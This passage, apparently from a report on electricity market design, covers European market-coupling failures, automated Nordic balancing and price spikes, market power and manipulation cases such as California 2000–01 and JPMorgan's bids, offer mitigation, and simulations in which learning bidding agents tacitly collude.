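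The exchanges sent two warnings of possible decoupling in 2025. On 7 October, a week after the switch to quarter-hour prices, the preliminary results were an hour late because one exchange could not load them into its trading system. The Market Coupling Steering Committee's *Update on SDAC and SIDC* (2025) reports that the exchanges warned of a full decoupling, in which every market would have cleared without the joint auction. The final confirmations arrived a few minutes later.

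Euphemia itself has been dependable. After the October switch, it found a first valid solution in an average of 5.9 minutes, with 30 minutes allowed. Even in the hardest session of 2025, it took less than 17 minutes. The weak points are the local systems that deliver bids to it and collect its results.

The three daily intraday auctions have less time for repairs and fail more often. The NEMO Committee reports a success rate of 99.18 percent for 2025, with 9 cancellations and 13 automatic partial decouplings. The cancellations alone account for the missing 0.82 percent of the 1,095 auctions, so the committee seems to count decoupled auctions as successes. If decouplings also count as failures, about one auction in 50 failed.

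A fault at one exchange can disrupt many others. On 31 January 2025, a change to data in OMIE's database stopped the exchange from producing its order book for the 15:00 auction. When the deadline passed at 15:12, the software automatically decoupled ten exchanges, according to SIDC (2025), the project that joins Europe's intraday markets. Only Italy and Greece stayed coupled. OMIE corrected the data, and the next auction worked.

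Several of these faults followed a deliberate change. In September 2025 another SIDC report (2025) attributed a decoupling to a wrong setting after planned maintenance at EPEX SPOT. An exchange cannot try a change on a small share of its auctions first, as advertising platforms do, but it can choose when to make the change. If EPEX SPOT had installed its June 2024 upgrade after that day's results, it would have had most of a day to repair the system before the next day-ahead auction. Other faults occur without any change. In January 2026 the Spanish grid operator's security analysis took too long, so OMIE did not have the results it needed for an intraday auction, according to SIDC (2026).

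Exchanges and grid operators have since tried to improve the fallback. The Austrian exchange EXAA, which stayed coupled in June 2024, announced common written guidance in its *SDAC Fallback Manual* (2025), in force from 30 September 2025. EXAA's *Research Around SDAC Fallback Concept* (March 2026) described a proposal to replace shadow auctions with continuous intraday trading, which would also set the reference price in any zone where every exchange had dropped out. The reference-price rule would not have helped Germany in June 2024, because some of the German market stayed coupled.

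### The Nordic operators automate their balancing

A failure in a balancing market leaves only minutes to arrange a fallback, compared with hours in the day-ahead auction. Until March 2025, control-room staff at the four Nordic system operators (Statnett in Norway, Svenska kraftnät in Sweden, Fingrid in Finland and Energinet in Denmark) chose by hand which balancing bids to use. They first offset shortages in some areas with surpluses in others, then bought what was still missing.

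An algorithm has chosen the bids since 4 March 2025. For every quarter-hour, each operator forecasts the surplus or shortage in its zones and requests an increase or decrease in power. The algorithm combines these requests with the bids and the spare capacity on the lines, and picks the cheapest combination. According to Fingrid's *Business Context*, bidders can change their bids until 45 minutes before the quarter-hour, and the instructions go out 7.5 minutes before it. Faster automatic reserves correct any remaining error.

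The algorithm therefore always works from a forecast. It does not wait to see whether a small imbalance will disappear, as a person in a control room might.

### What shadow operation could predict

Before the change, the operators tested the algorithm in shadow operation, which means running it on live data without acting on its results. They presented the findings in September 2024 in Nordic Balancing Model's *Shadow Operation of the new nordic mFRR energy activation market* (2024), a webinar from their joint program. (mFRR is the industry's name for reserves that operators activate by instruction.)

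The tests suggested that the grid's frequency would be about as steady as before, but with much more balancing activity. The operators used none of these reserves 13 percent of the time under manual balancing, compared with 0.1 percent with the algorithm. The share of quarter-hours in which some plants increased output while others decreased it rose from 21 to 77 percent.

The webinar included an example of how raising output at some plants while lowering it at others saves money, though it can look wasteful. Area A is short of 51 MW and area B has a surplus of 50 MW. Power is already flowing from A to B at the line's limit. Producers in A ask €30 per megawatt-hour to increase output. Producers in B will pay the operator €70 per megawatt-hour to produce less, because they save fuel and can keep the money from power they have already sold.

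| | Control-room staff | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Flow from A to B | 50 MW lower | Unchanged |
| Change in output in A | +1 MW | +51 MW |
| Change in output in B | None | −50 MW |
| Operators pay, per hour | €30 | €1,530 |
| Operators receive, per hour | Nothing | €3,500 |

The algorithm leaves the operators €2,000 an hour better off by replacing expensive production in B with cheap production in A. But it changes 101 MW of output to correct a net shortage of 1 MW, and the calculation leaves out wear on the equipment and the chance that a plant fails to follow its instruction.

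Shadow operation also predicted sharper price spikes. When a line has no spare capacity, the algorithm has to meet each request with local bids, however expensive. In a simulation of one quarter-hour on 5 April 2024, the Finnish price jumped to €2,500 per megawatt-hour because the test system had no import capacity available. According to the webinar, the real system might have had more.

The test used bids that companies had written for the old market and had "no operator in the loop", so it could not show how people would react to the algorithm's choices. Outsiders had little chance to look for other problems because the operators had published little of the data, according to Montel's *A new chapter for Nordic grid balancing*.

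### A late and cautious start

The operators postponed the change several times. A reassessment in 2020 delayed it by six months, according to Fingrid's *Nordic Roadmap updated* (2020). In October 2024 the operators abandoned a planned start date of 3 December, partly because Statnett needed more time to make sure automated balancing would be safe, according to MNI's *Nordics Delay New mFRR Energy Market to 2025* (2024).

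They also had a plan for returning to manual balancing, described in Svenska kraftnät's *BSP Go-live for mFRR EAM* (2024). Most bidders would send their bids to both the old and the new system for about two weeks before the start and for three days after it. During those three days, the four operators could jointly decide to switch back, which should take no more than three hours. Svenska kraftnät planned to have extra staff on site around the clock.

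For day-to-day protection, the operators bought more automatic reserves, known as aFRR. From 3 March they bought 500 MW in each direction for every hour, up from between 200 and 400 MW (MNI, *Nordic TSOs to Increase aFRR Procurement to 500MW*, 2025). The operators explained in *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR)* (Nordic TSOs, 2025) that starting so many new procedures and tools at once posed risks to the grid, and that the extra reserves would limit the consequences.

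Norway added a reserve that the algorithm could not use. From 4 March, Statnett contracted 800 MW for severe faults and kept it out of the ordinary market, according to its *Report on balancing 2026* (2026). Statnett did not have to activate any of it in 2025.

To detect bidders that have lost contact, the new system sends each bidder an empty test message every five minutes. If a bidder does not answer, the algorithm ignores its bids for the next two quarter-hours or until the bidder answers again. If too few bids remain, control-room staff can agree on a quantity and a price with companies by phone.

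### Steadier frequency

The Nordic grid's frequency is meant to stay between 49.9 and 50.1 Hz, and the operators aim for no more than 10,000 minutes a year outside that range. Fingrid's *Frequency quality analysis 2025* reports a total of 10,571 minutes in 2024 and 5,218 in 2025, after adjusting for missing measurements. Statnett reports almost the same figures and credits the new market with the improvement.

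The monthly figures, which Fingrid did not adjust, suggest that the new market was only one cause:

| Minutes outside the normal range | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 759 | 678 | −11% |
| February | 788 | 322 | −59% |
| March to December | 9,042 | 4,201 | −54% |

The frequency was already much better in February 2025 than in February 2024, although the algorithm did not start until 4 March. After that date, the extra automatic reserves should also have helped. In *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR) in Q1/2026* (December 2025), the Nordic TSOs credited the new market, the switch to quarter-hour trading and the arrival of fast batteries. The figures cannot separate these effects, but they show that automated balancing did not make the frequency worse.

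### Prices of minus €10,000

Prices became much less stable. The balancing market affects even companies that never bid in it, because it largely determines the imbalance price. A company pays or receives this price for the difference between its schedule and its actual production or consumption. At an imbalance price of −€10,000 per megawatt-hour, a wind farm that produces 1 megawatt-hour more than planned has to pay €10,000.

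The price fell that low in parts of Sweden on 23 March 2025, according to *15 minute resolution in power markets* (Shinde, 2025). Four days earlier, the Nordic countries had begun setting these prices for each quarter-hour. Shinde, an analyst at Montel, also saw prices move from deeply negative to high within minutes.

An even earlier −€10,000 price was a mistake. On 9 March the algorithm used too low a figure for the transmission capacity between southern Sweden and western Denmark. Svenska kraftnät's *Incorrect price in the mFRR Energy Activation Market on March 9th* explains that the algorithm therefore activated more bids than necessary in two Swedish zones and eastern Denmark. A rerun with the right figure gave a price of −€500. The operators could correct the price afterward, but some plants had already changed their output unnecessarily.

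A real surplus can produce the same price as a typing error, and a bidder that sees only the price cannot tell which caused it. In a later case, Finland produced more and consumed less than planned, while construction work and a cable fault limited its exports. *Significant surplus in Finland's electricity system*, published by Fingrid, reports that Fingrid needed so many reductions in output that the price fell to −€10,000.

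Two features of the new market made extreme prices more likely even without errors. First, very small requests could set the price for everyone, because the algorithm almost always activated something. On 2 June 2025 Energinet began treating any Danish request below 25 MW as zero, according to *Nordic Electricity Market* (2025) by eSett, the company that calculates the Nordic imbalance bills. Quarter-hours with no activation then became more common again in Denmark.

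Like Euphemia with block orders, the algorithm may also reject a cheap all-or-nothing bid that exceeds the amount needed, and choose a much more expensive bid that it can accept in part. Shinde suggests that companies could help by making smaller bids.

In Sweden, Svenska kraftnät (2025) reports correcting prices by hand in 15 quarter-hours between 25 April and 6 June, fewer than one in 250. Staff recalculated each price as if improvements the operator had already decided on were in place. In late June, Svenska kraftnät (2025) published its principles for such corrections, arguing that extreme prices harm the market when companies can hardly predict them.

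### Bids that operators chose not to use

The operators often did not activate the bids the algorithm selected. Fingrid's *Change to the price determination principle in the mFRR energy market* (2025) says this happened more often than expected. By the time the bids were due to take effect, the state of the grid and the need for balancing had changed, so using all of them was no longer appropriate.

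The algorithm had correctly found the cheapest way to meet the operators' requests. But those requests were forecasts of how much power the operators would need at the moment of delivery. Shadow operation could not have shown how often the forecasts would differ from the actual need by enough for someone to intervene, because nobody was there to intervene.

Human intervention helped the grid but did not always correct the price. Fingrid already raised or lowered the price to match any extra bids it needed, but when it used fewer bids than the algorithm had selected, the price stayed at the level the algorithm had set.

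Suppose the algorithm expects Finland to be short of 100 MW and selects bids costing up to €400 per megawatt-hour. The wind then picks up, and Fingrid uses only 20 MW, from bids costing up to €80. Under the old rule, a company that had produced too little still paid €400 for each missing megawatt-hour, a price set by bids from plants that had never received an instruction.

Since 3 September 2025, the last bid selected in Finland has set the price whenever Fingrid has had to depart from the Nordic result. In the example, the price would be €80. Finland becomes a separate price area for that quarter-hour, even if the lines to its neighbors have spare capacity.

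The new rule brings the price closer to what happened on the grid, but it also makes the price depend on a decision that bidders cannot foresee. Fingrid has tried to reveal these decisions sooner. In December 2025 it began a trial of publishing provisional prices as it activates bids, according to Fingrid's *Real-time publication of mFRR energy prices has started* (2025). The final prices follow within 30 minutes of the end of the quarter-hour.

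### The market in 2026

In the second quarter of 2026, there were fewer quarter-hours with imbalance prices above €1,000 and €5,000 than in 2025, according to eSett's *Nordic Electricity Market* (2026). In January and February, however, cold weather pushed up demand, and imbalance prices reached their highest level in recent years.

Volatile prices may have encouraged companies to forecast more carefully, because they risked paying thousands of euros for a megawatt-hour. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, eSett describes a clear fall in Danish imbalances since the new market began and considers the price swings a likely reason.

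The operators have gradually given up the extra automatic reserves. From July 2026 they planned to buy 200 to 250 MW for increases in power and 250 to 325 MW for decreases, instead of 500 MW for each. *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR) in Q3/2026* (Nordic TSOs, 2026) reports that frequency quality was still within the operators' goal in early 2026.

The price spikes also have causes outside the software. *The impact of EU balancing rules on the electricity market* (2026), from the Swedish energy research body Energiforsk, links them to congestion between Swedish zones combined with the switch to balancing each area according to its own surplus or shortage. Better pricing rules can stop unused bids from setting the price, but they cannot increase transmission capacity between zones.

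## Market power and the exploitation of market rules

Congestion divides a grid into smaller markets with fewer sellers, and sometimes leaves customers dependent on one seller. That seller can raise the price as far as the rules allow, even if the software works perfectly. Other sellers have made money by studying the clearing rules and designing bids that trigger payments meant for someone else.

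### A seller that nobody can replace

In the two-node example, customers at B need 150 megawatts (MW) but can import only 100 MW, so the generator at B sells 50 MW whatever price it asks. If it asks $1,000 per megawatt-hour instead of its cost of $50, its revenue rises from $2,500 to $50,000 an hour, and the customers' bill rises from $7,500 to $150,000.

B's generator has less than 30 percent of this grid's capacity, so a regulator that looked only at market shares might see nothing wrong.

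A seller can also profit by raising the price when it isn't indispensable. Suppose a company owns 500 MW of capacity that costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run, and the price is $50. It earns $10,000 an hour after running costs. If it holds back 100 MW and the price rises to $70, it earns $16,000 an hour on the remaining 400 MW. It can hold capacity back physically, by reporting a plant as unavailable, or economically, by asking so much that the auction doesn't select the plant.

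Xu and Stiewe (2026), in *Competitive effects of transmission constraints in the German electricity market*, looked for withholding at 25 German coal and gas units from 2022 to 2024. They modeled when each unit would have run if its owner had taken the price as given, and compared that with when it did run. When Germany had little spare import capacity, losing another gigawatt of it raised the odds of suspected withholding by 15 percent. The withholding is only suspected because a model of this kind can't account for every legitimate reason for a plant to stand idle.

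### Testing for pivotal suppliers

The standard test removes the largest seller and checks whether the others could still meet demand:

residual supply index = (total supply − largest seller's supply) ÷ demand

If the index is below 1, the largest seller is a pivotal supplier, because the others can't meet demand without it. At B, total supply is 180 MW (100 MW over the line and 80 MW from the local generator), so the index is 100 ÷ 150, or 0.67.

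A stricter version removes the three largest sellers together:

three-supplier index = (total supply − supply of the three largest sellers) ÷ demand

Suppose four companies owned 20 MW each at B. Without one of them, the index would be 160 ÷ 150, or 1.07, so none would be pivotal alone. Without three of them, it would be 0.80, so any three would be jointly pivotal. Monitors often use the three-seller test, which is stricter, because a few large sellers may keep prices high together even without an agreement. The *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), by the monitoring department of California's system operator, CAISO, explains that this danger is high in electricity markets because demand hardly responds to price and new plants take a long time to build.

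The report counts the hours in which California's day-ahead market failed each version of the test:

| Sellers removed | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | 44 | 26 | 24 | 0 |
| The two largest | 79 | 75 | 97 | 7 |
| The three largest | 130 | 129 | 176 | 23 |

New batteries and lower demand explain much of the improvement in 2025. But the real-time market, which covers a much larger area of the western United States, failed the three-supplier test in 535 quarter-hours, up from 363 in 2024. Most of the 2025 failures occurred between 6 and 9 in the evening.

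PJM, the mid-Atlantic operator, has a tighter market. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) found that three suppliers were jointly pivotal in the day-ahead market on 348 days in 2025, compared with 181 in 2024. The number rose mainly because more days had very high peak demand.

### California in 2000 and 2001

California opened its wholesale electricity market in 1998. Its large utilities had sold many of their power stations and bought most of their electricity at short-term prices, while the state had frozen the rates they could charge most customers. Wholesale prices soared in the summer of 2000. By early 2001 the grid operator was imposing rolling blackouts, and in April the utility Pacific Gas and Electric filed for bankruptcy.

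Sellers pushed prices up by withholding capacity. Traders, most famously at Enron, exploited differences between rules through trades that added nothing to the supply. California capped the price of power from inside the state but sometimes paid more for imports, so traders bought power in California, scheduled it out of the state and sold it back as an import. Others collected payments for relieving congestion without relieving any.

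*Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) estimated what power would have cost if every plant had offered its output at cost. Wholesale electricity cost $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 and more than four times as much, $8.98 billion, a year later. The paper attributed 59 percent of the increase, or about $4.1 billion, to market power and 21 percent to higher production costs. The other 20 percent was competitive rent, the extra profit that cheap plants make in any market when more expensive plants set the price.

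The dispute over these figures is partly about the benchmark. Low rainfall had reduced hydropower, natural gas had become expensive and demand had grown, which would have raised prices even in a perfectly competitive market. The estimate allows for higher fuel costs, but a simple benchmark can miss other costs. In *Measuring Welfare in Restructured Electricity Markets*, Mansur argues that the common method ignores limits on how plants start and change output, and so overstates the loss from market power. Mansur tested this in the PJM market and measured wasted production costs instead of prices, so the result doesn't give a corrected figure for California. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak had earlier argued the opposite in *Diagnosing Market Power in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2000), saying that their calculation gave a lower bound.

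High margins also don't prove that sellers had begun to behave worse. Puller, whom Xu and Stiewe cite, pointed out that the same behavior brings higher margins when demand responds less to price.

Bad design also contributed. In *Trading Inefficiencies in California's Electricity Markets*, Borenstein, Bushnell and colleagues studied why day-ahead and real-time prices drifted so far apart from May 2000. They blamed rapidly changing rules and market conditions, including one large buyer's attempt to push prices down. A later version, *Inefficiencies and Market Power in Financial Arbitrage* (2006), concluded that most firms had avoided trades that would have narrowed the gap because they didn't know whether regulators would penalize them.

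Scarcity, bad design and market power are hard to separate because each made the others worse. A shortage makes sellers pivotal, and utilities that buy at short-term prices must pay whatever those sellers ask. In the first two years, prices were close to competitive in months of low demand and well above that level in the summer, which fits this explanation. Market power was probably a large part of the problem in summer 2000, but the 59 percent estimate is less precise than it looks. The data also end in October 2000, before the blackouts of 2001.

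### Bids designed to collect side payments

In the earlier example, the operator needed plant D but the market price didn't cover the plant's costs, so the operator paid the difference. A bidder can exploit such a rule by looking for bids that trigger the payment when nobody needs the plant.

US regulators concluded that a JPMorgan subsidiary exploited electricity market rules in California and the Midwest between September 2010 and November 2012. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes 12 bidding strategies. The company controlled several old gas-fired plants, most of them in Southern California, whose running costs were usually above the market price of power. Its bids made the plants appear cheap enough for the clearing software to select them. Other parts of the bids then entitled the company to payments far above market prices.

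The first strategy used two units at Huntington Beach, which had rarely run and had been losing money. From September 2010 to March 2011, the results were:

| Huntington Beach units | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue at market prices | 21.9 |
| Fuel and operating costs | −29.5 |
| Side payments | 34.6 |
| Profit before rent | 27.0 |

An internal spreadsheet projected profits of $1.5 billion to $2 billion by 2018 if the strategy worked for all the company's California plants.

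It exploited ordinary features of the software. The clearing calculation covered one day at a time, kept within each plant's stated physical limits, and treated the offered price as the plant's cost. These simplifications are reasonable if owners bid in good faith, but the software could not distinguish plants that needed help covering their costs from those whose owners were trying to collect that help.

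Closing gaps in the rules one at a time was slow. The two operators made five urgent requests for rule changes because of the company's bids, and FERC approved them all. But the company started 10 of the 12 strategies after the investigation had begun. In October 2010 a member of the Midwest operator's staff overrode the software to stop a Michigan plant from receiving about $2.5 million for running on $123,000 worth of gas.

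In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay a penalty of $285 million and return $125 million, of which $124 million went to California's customers. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules. CAISO, the grid operator, credited its own monitoring with detecting the bids (*ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers*, 2013).

FERC did not need to show that each strategy broke a specific market rule. After Enron, Congress gave it broad power to punish manipulation, and FERC has since argued that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive". A general ban on fraud covers tricks that nobody has thought of yet, but it leaves honest traders less sure of what they may do. Such uncertainty had already led traders in California to leave useful trades undone.

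California has also lowered the limit on what gas plants can claim for running at minimum output. They could once claim up to twice their estimated cost, and the usual limit is now 125 percent. CAISO's monitors estimate that 54 percent of the side payments to gas plants in 2025, about $72 million, went to plants that claimed more than 120 percent of their estimated cost. Such claims can be legitimate, but many owners bid close to the limit.

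Batteries have brought new ways to exploit market rules. RTO Insider's *CAISO Department of Market Monitoring (DMM)* reports that FERC approved fines against Sonoran West Solar Holdings, which had given misleading figures for how much charge its batteries held and received side payments it was not due.

### Replacing high offers

A fine arrives years after the event, so six US operators also screen offers before they set the price. In *Strategic bid response under automated market power mitigation in electricity markets*, Fusar Bassini, Adelowo and colleagues (2025) describe the steps in New York and New England:

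1. The software checks whether a seller is pivotal or a line is congested.
2. If so, it compares the seller's offer with a reference level, an estimate of a competitive offer based on the plant's costs, its past offers or past prices.
3. If the offer exceeds the reference level by more than a set tolerance, the software calculates how much the offer raises the market price.
4. If the effect is large enough, the software replaces the offer with the reference level.

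Suppose the generator at B has a reference level of $50 and a tolerance of $25. The software leaves an offer of $75 unchanged but replaces an offer of $90 with $50, so the owner earns less by asking for $90 than by asking for $75. The tolerance therefore works as a price cap with a penalty for exceeding it.

California's version has no such tolerance. When a line is congested and too few sellers can relieve it, the software lowers their offers to an estimate of their costs or to the general market price, whichever is higher.

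Operators seldom have to intervene much. In California's day-ahead market in 2025, an average of 3,855 MW of offers per hour was subject to mitigation. The software lowered about 28 percent of them, which raised the affected plants' output by only about 27 MW. In PJM, the operator capped offers to relieve local congestion in 2.1 percent of unit-hours in the day-ahead market and 1.4 percent in real time.

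Low figures may mean that the threat works, or that the limits are too loose to matter. Fusar Bassini and colleagues tried to find out which by comparing offers just above and just below the point where screening starts, using data from 2018 and 2019. About 30 to 40 percent of bidders lowered their highest offers when they expected screening, typically by $4 to $5 per megawatt-hour in New England and $9 to $10 in New York. But the effect on the whole market was too small to detect. The limits have not changed since the early 2000s, and nobody had tested them against data before this study. In a simulation, tighter limits saved buyers between $350,000 and $980,000 in each affected hour, but they affected at most 33 hours a year.

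PJM's screening also has a gap, because its software sometimes uses an offer at a price the owner chose, even after the owner has failed the three-supplier test. Plants can submit this offer alongside one based on cost. Monitoring Analytics reports that plants with local market power asked for more than their costs in about one in six cases where they set a real-time price. The firm wants PJM to use the cost-based offer whenever an owner fails the test. FERC has approved an improved process, but PJM can't adopt it until it completes a software upgrade that is already years late.

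### Must-offer duties and forward contracts

Mitigation can lower the price of an offer, but it doesn't stop an owner from withholding capacity. If B's owner claimed that half of its 80 MW was out of order, customers would be 10 MW short and the price would rise to the penalty level or the cap, even if the other half were offered at cost. Many markets therefore require owners to offer all their available capacity, at least when customers already pay them to keep it ready.

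PJM pays for such readiness through separate capacity auctions, and exempted wind, solar, batteries and some other sources from having to take part. Monitoring Analytics estimated that the exemption raised the revenue from one auction by $4.1 billion, or nearly 40 percent, according to Utility Dive. The estimate depends on assumptions about what the exempt owners would have offered. PJM has since changed its rules so that an exemption is no defense against claims of market power.

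Forward contracts reduce the incentive to withhold power. The company with 500 MW gained $6,000 an hour by holding back 100 MW. If it had already sold 400 MW at $50, holding back 100 MW would leave it with only the power it had already sold, and its profit would fall from $10,000 to $8,000 an hour. California's utilities had few such contracts in 2000. The protection weakens over time if high short-term prices make the next round of contracts more expensive.

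A seller can also sell too much in advance. If the company had sold 600 MW, it would have to buy 100 MW at the market price, so it would gain from a lower price and might run a plant at a loss to push the price down. Xu and Stiewe found signs of this too. When Germany had little spare export capacity, losing another gigawatt of it raised the odds by 16 percent that a plant ran when it should have been off.

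### Monitors with access to the bids

FERC requires the US markets it regulates to have a monitor. PJM's monitor, Monitoring Analytics, is a separate company. Its presentation *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) describes it as independent of market participants and of PJM's management and board. It examines the bidders, the operator and the market rules. California's monitors work for the operator, but they too publish detailed criticism of its markets.

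Electricity market monitors see the offers and can estimate the costs behind them, so they can find patterns they could not detect from prices alone, as they did with JPMorgan's bids. In search advertising, outsiders learned how Google had been adjusting its auction only through a lawsuit.

Monitors can't impose fines, and operators can ignore their advice. PJM's monitor, Monitoring Analytics, first recommended in 2009 that the market's rules explicitly require offers at short-run cost, and PJM still hasn't adopted this. The monitor nevertheless judged the results of PJM's energy market competitive in 2025, because the plants that set the price mostly made offers close to their costs, though it described the structure of local markets as not competitive.

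### Scarcity prices and market power

Generators object that mitigation can hold prices down when they ought to rise. High prices in a shortage encourage customers to use less and investors to build more. If software replaces every high offer, some plants may never earn enough to cover their fixed costs. The trade group America's Power (2025) made a similar argument against a lower price cap in PJM's capacity auction, saying that prices should rise when supply is tight to keep and attract power stations.

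The usual reply is that a scarcity price doesn't require a high offer. If B's generator breaks down and customers are 10 MW short, the price rises to the penalty level even though every offer is at cost. If the generator works but its owner asks for $5,000, the price may be just as high without a shortage. Mitigation prevents the high price only in the second case.

This reply depends on the operator applying shortage prices. PJM did so in 147 five-minute intervals in 2025, more than half of them during a June heatwave. But in 1,824 intervals, more than one of its dispatch calculations showed a reserve shortage. Some of those shortages may have existed only in a forecast. If many were real, generators have a fair complaint, and the remedy is to apply shortage prices more consistently while still mitigating high offers.

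Mitigation can also force an owner to sell at a loss if the reference level is too low. Owners of gas plants can ask for a correction when fuel prices jump. Batteries are harder to assess because their main cost is often losing the chance to sell the same energy later at a higher price, and nobody knows that price in advance. Batteries made up 43 percent of the day-ahead offers subject to mitigation in California in 2025.

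## Learning agents as bidders in power markets

A battery owner has to decide every few minutes whether to sell stored energy now or wait for a better price. A trader can do this for one large battery but not for dozens of small ones, which is why many owners use bidding agents. Some follow rules that people wrote, while others learn from experience which bids earn the most. In experiments, learning agents have kept prices high without being instructed to.

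### Batteries that bid for themselves

Suppose a battery could sell a megawatt-hour now for $60, and its software forecasts a price of $90 at 7 p.m. The software offers the energy at $90, so the battery sells now only if the price is at least as high as the evening forecast. When the forecast changes, the software changes the offer.

Such software is in ordinary commercial use. Tesla's Autobidder has traded for the Hornsdale battery in South Australia. Habitat Energy, a British company, uses both software and human traders to trade power for batteries in Britain, Australia and Texas. It is harder to say how many batteries have bids submitted without a person checking them, because a bid is a list of prices and quantities that looks the same whether a person or software produced it.

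It is even harder to say how many agents learn by trial and error. The battery in the example needs a good forecast, which may come from machine learning, but a fixed rule can turn that forecast into an offer. Such an agent takes the price as given, whereas one that learns from its own profits can also adapt to the effect of its bids on the price.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou write that market participants increasingly experiment with learning-based bidding. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) lists better forecasting and managed car charging among current uses of AI, but describes adoption as uneven. In one of the clearer successes, a forecasting tool from the startup Open Climate Fix halved the British operator's solar forecasting errors, which saves £30 million a year in reserve costs, according to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy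 transition* (2026). Automated bidding is well established, but there is little public evidence that agents learning by trial and error control much capacity.

### The pricing experiment of 2020

The worry about learning agents comes largely from an experiment that Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published in 2020. They let simple programs set prices for competing firms, over and over, in a simulated market. Each program used Q-learning, which stores its experience in a table. A row stands for the prices that the firms charged last time, a column for a price the program could charge next, and each cell holds an estimate of the profit that would follow, now and later. After each round, the program updates one cell:

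new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit now + δ × best estimate in the next row)

Here α is the speed of learning, and δ is the weight on future profit. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, but early on it often tries others at random.

The programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou quote the 2020 paper's conclusion that the programs did so "purely by trial and error", without communicating or having prior knowledge of the market. This is tacit collusion, in which repeated interaction keeps prices above the competitive level without any agreement.

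A program that remembers the last prices can punish a rival for undercutting. Suppose two firms each earn 100 a round at a high price. One undercuts the other and earns 150 that round. If the other responds with a price war in which both earn 60 a round for two rounds, the firm that undercut earns 270 over the three rounds instead of 300. A program that has tried this often enough will stop undercutting, without being told that its rival will retaliate.

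Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the experiment. Their Q-learners earned profits 86 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When Tran and Yu forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 times as much in the next round, and the forced cut lost money.

### Four generators on seven nodes

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou asked whether the same thing could happen in a power auction. Their simulated grid has seven nodes and four generators, with capacities of 42, 35, 40 and 40 megawatts (MW). A standard clearing calculation sets how much each generator produces and the price at each node.

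The agents trained in 18 versions of this market, which combined three levels of total demand (66, 85 and 96 MW), three sets of generating costs, and a grid with or without binding line limits. In one set of costs, every generator produces at €20 per megawatt-hour. In the most unequal set, one produces at €1 and another at €40.

Each agent chooses one number, a slope, which the software turns into offers for twelve equal blocks of capacity. With a slope of 24, a generator with a cost of €20 offers its first block at €21 and its last at €43. Slopes can go as high as 4,000. After each clearing, an agent sees its own output, its own profit and the price at every node, but not the other agents' bids.

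The agents trained for 100,000 clearings in each version, equivalent to almost a year of five-minute auctions. They bid at random for the first 4,000 and experimented less and less after that. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou measured the results over the last 10,000.

Markups were generally modest without line limits. All the generators could then compete for all the demand, and the three smallest could have met even the highest demand without the largest. Markups were much higher with line limits, and rose further when demand was higher or when the generators' costs were more alike.

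A generator behind a congested transmission line can charge more without help from its rivals, so high prices don't prove collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore ran three tests on each of three suspicious cases, all with transmission limits.

In the first test, they forced one generator to bid for the highest immediate profit and checked whether the others temporarily lowered their offers, reducing its gain. In the second, they retrained the agents with almost no memory and almost no weight on future profit, which should make collusion much harder to learn. In the third, the agents took turns making the bid that was most profitable at that moment. If collusion had been holding prices up, the first agent to do so should gain briefly, and profits should then fall below their earlier level.

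| Case | Forced deviation | Short-sighted agents | Taking turns | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, very unequal costs | All three rivals punish it | Punishment disappears, bids do not fall consistently | Short gain, then generally lower profits | Partly tacit collusion |
| Low demand, moderately unequal costs | Two of three rivals punish it | Punishment disappears, bids do not fall consistently | Short gain, then lower profits for all | Partly tacit collusion |
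| Medium demand, very unequal costs | No clear punishment | Little change | No such pattern | Network market power |

In the second case, one generator left the other two to punish the deviator. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that it did not need to take part, because those two had enough competitive capacity to do so without it.

### How much the simulation proves

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou expected the retrained, short-sighted agents to bid more competitively, but bids did not systematically fall, which is hard to square with the collusion explanation. They count the test as supporting collusion in the first two cases because the punishment disappeared. That is reasonable evidence about how the agents behave, but if prices stay high without punishment, collusion may have added little to what customers paid in these markets, and line limits may have caused most of the harm.

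The apparent punishment could also be an agent's best reply to a rival's lower price. Tran and Yu calculate that in the pricing game, even a firm that cares only about its current profit lowers its price by 29 to 44 percent of a rival's cut. The power-market test has no comparable baseline. Retraining without memory cannot distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that cannot remember the last clearing can neither punish a rival nor adapt to it. The results of the third test are harder to explain as best replies, and they point to collusion in the same two cases.

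The design made collusion easier to find but did not guarantee it. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou adapted the grid from an earlier study, where it was built to allow strong collusion. They chose the three cases because they looked suspicious, so two out of three is not an estimate of how common collusion would be. During training, the part of the software that judges each agent's bids could use joint information about the market, which competing companies would not normally share. The agents were therefore less independent than rival bidders should be.

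Demand, costs and the grid also stayed the same for all 100,000 clearings. When only bids can move the price, an agent can attribute a sudden drop to a rival, but on a real grid the drop could also come from a change in the wind. This uncertainty should make punishment harder to learn, though random changes can keep competition weak in other ways. In a simulated trading market with random noise, Tran and Yu's Q-learners went 86 percent of the way from competitive to cartel trading without punishing one another. When the programs tried trading more aggressively, the noise happened to produce poor results, and they stopped trying it too soon.

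A real owner would also never let an agent learn as these did. Bidding random slopes of up to 4,000 for two weeks would leave a plant idle much of the time and could produce absurd prices the rest of the time. The owner would train the agent in a simulation first, so how it bids would depend on the simulated rivals.

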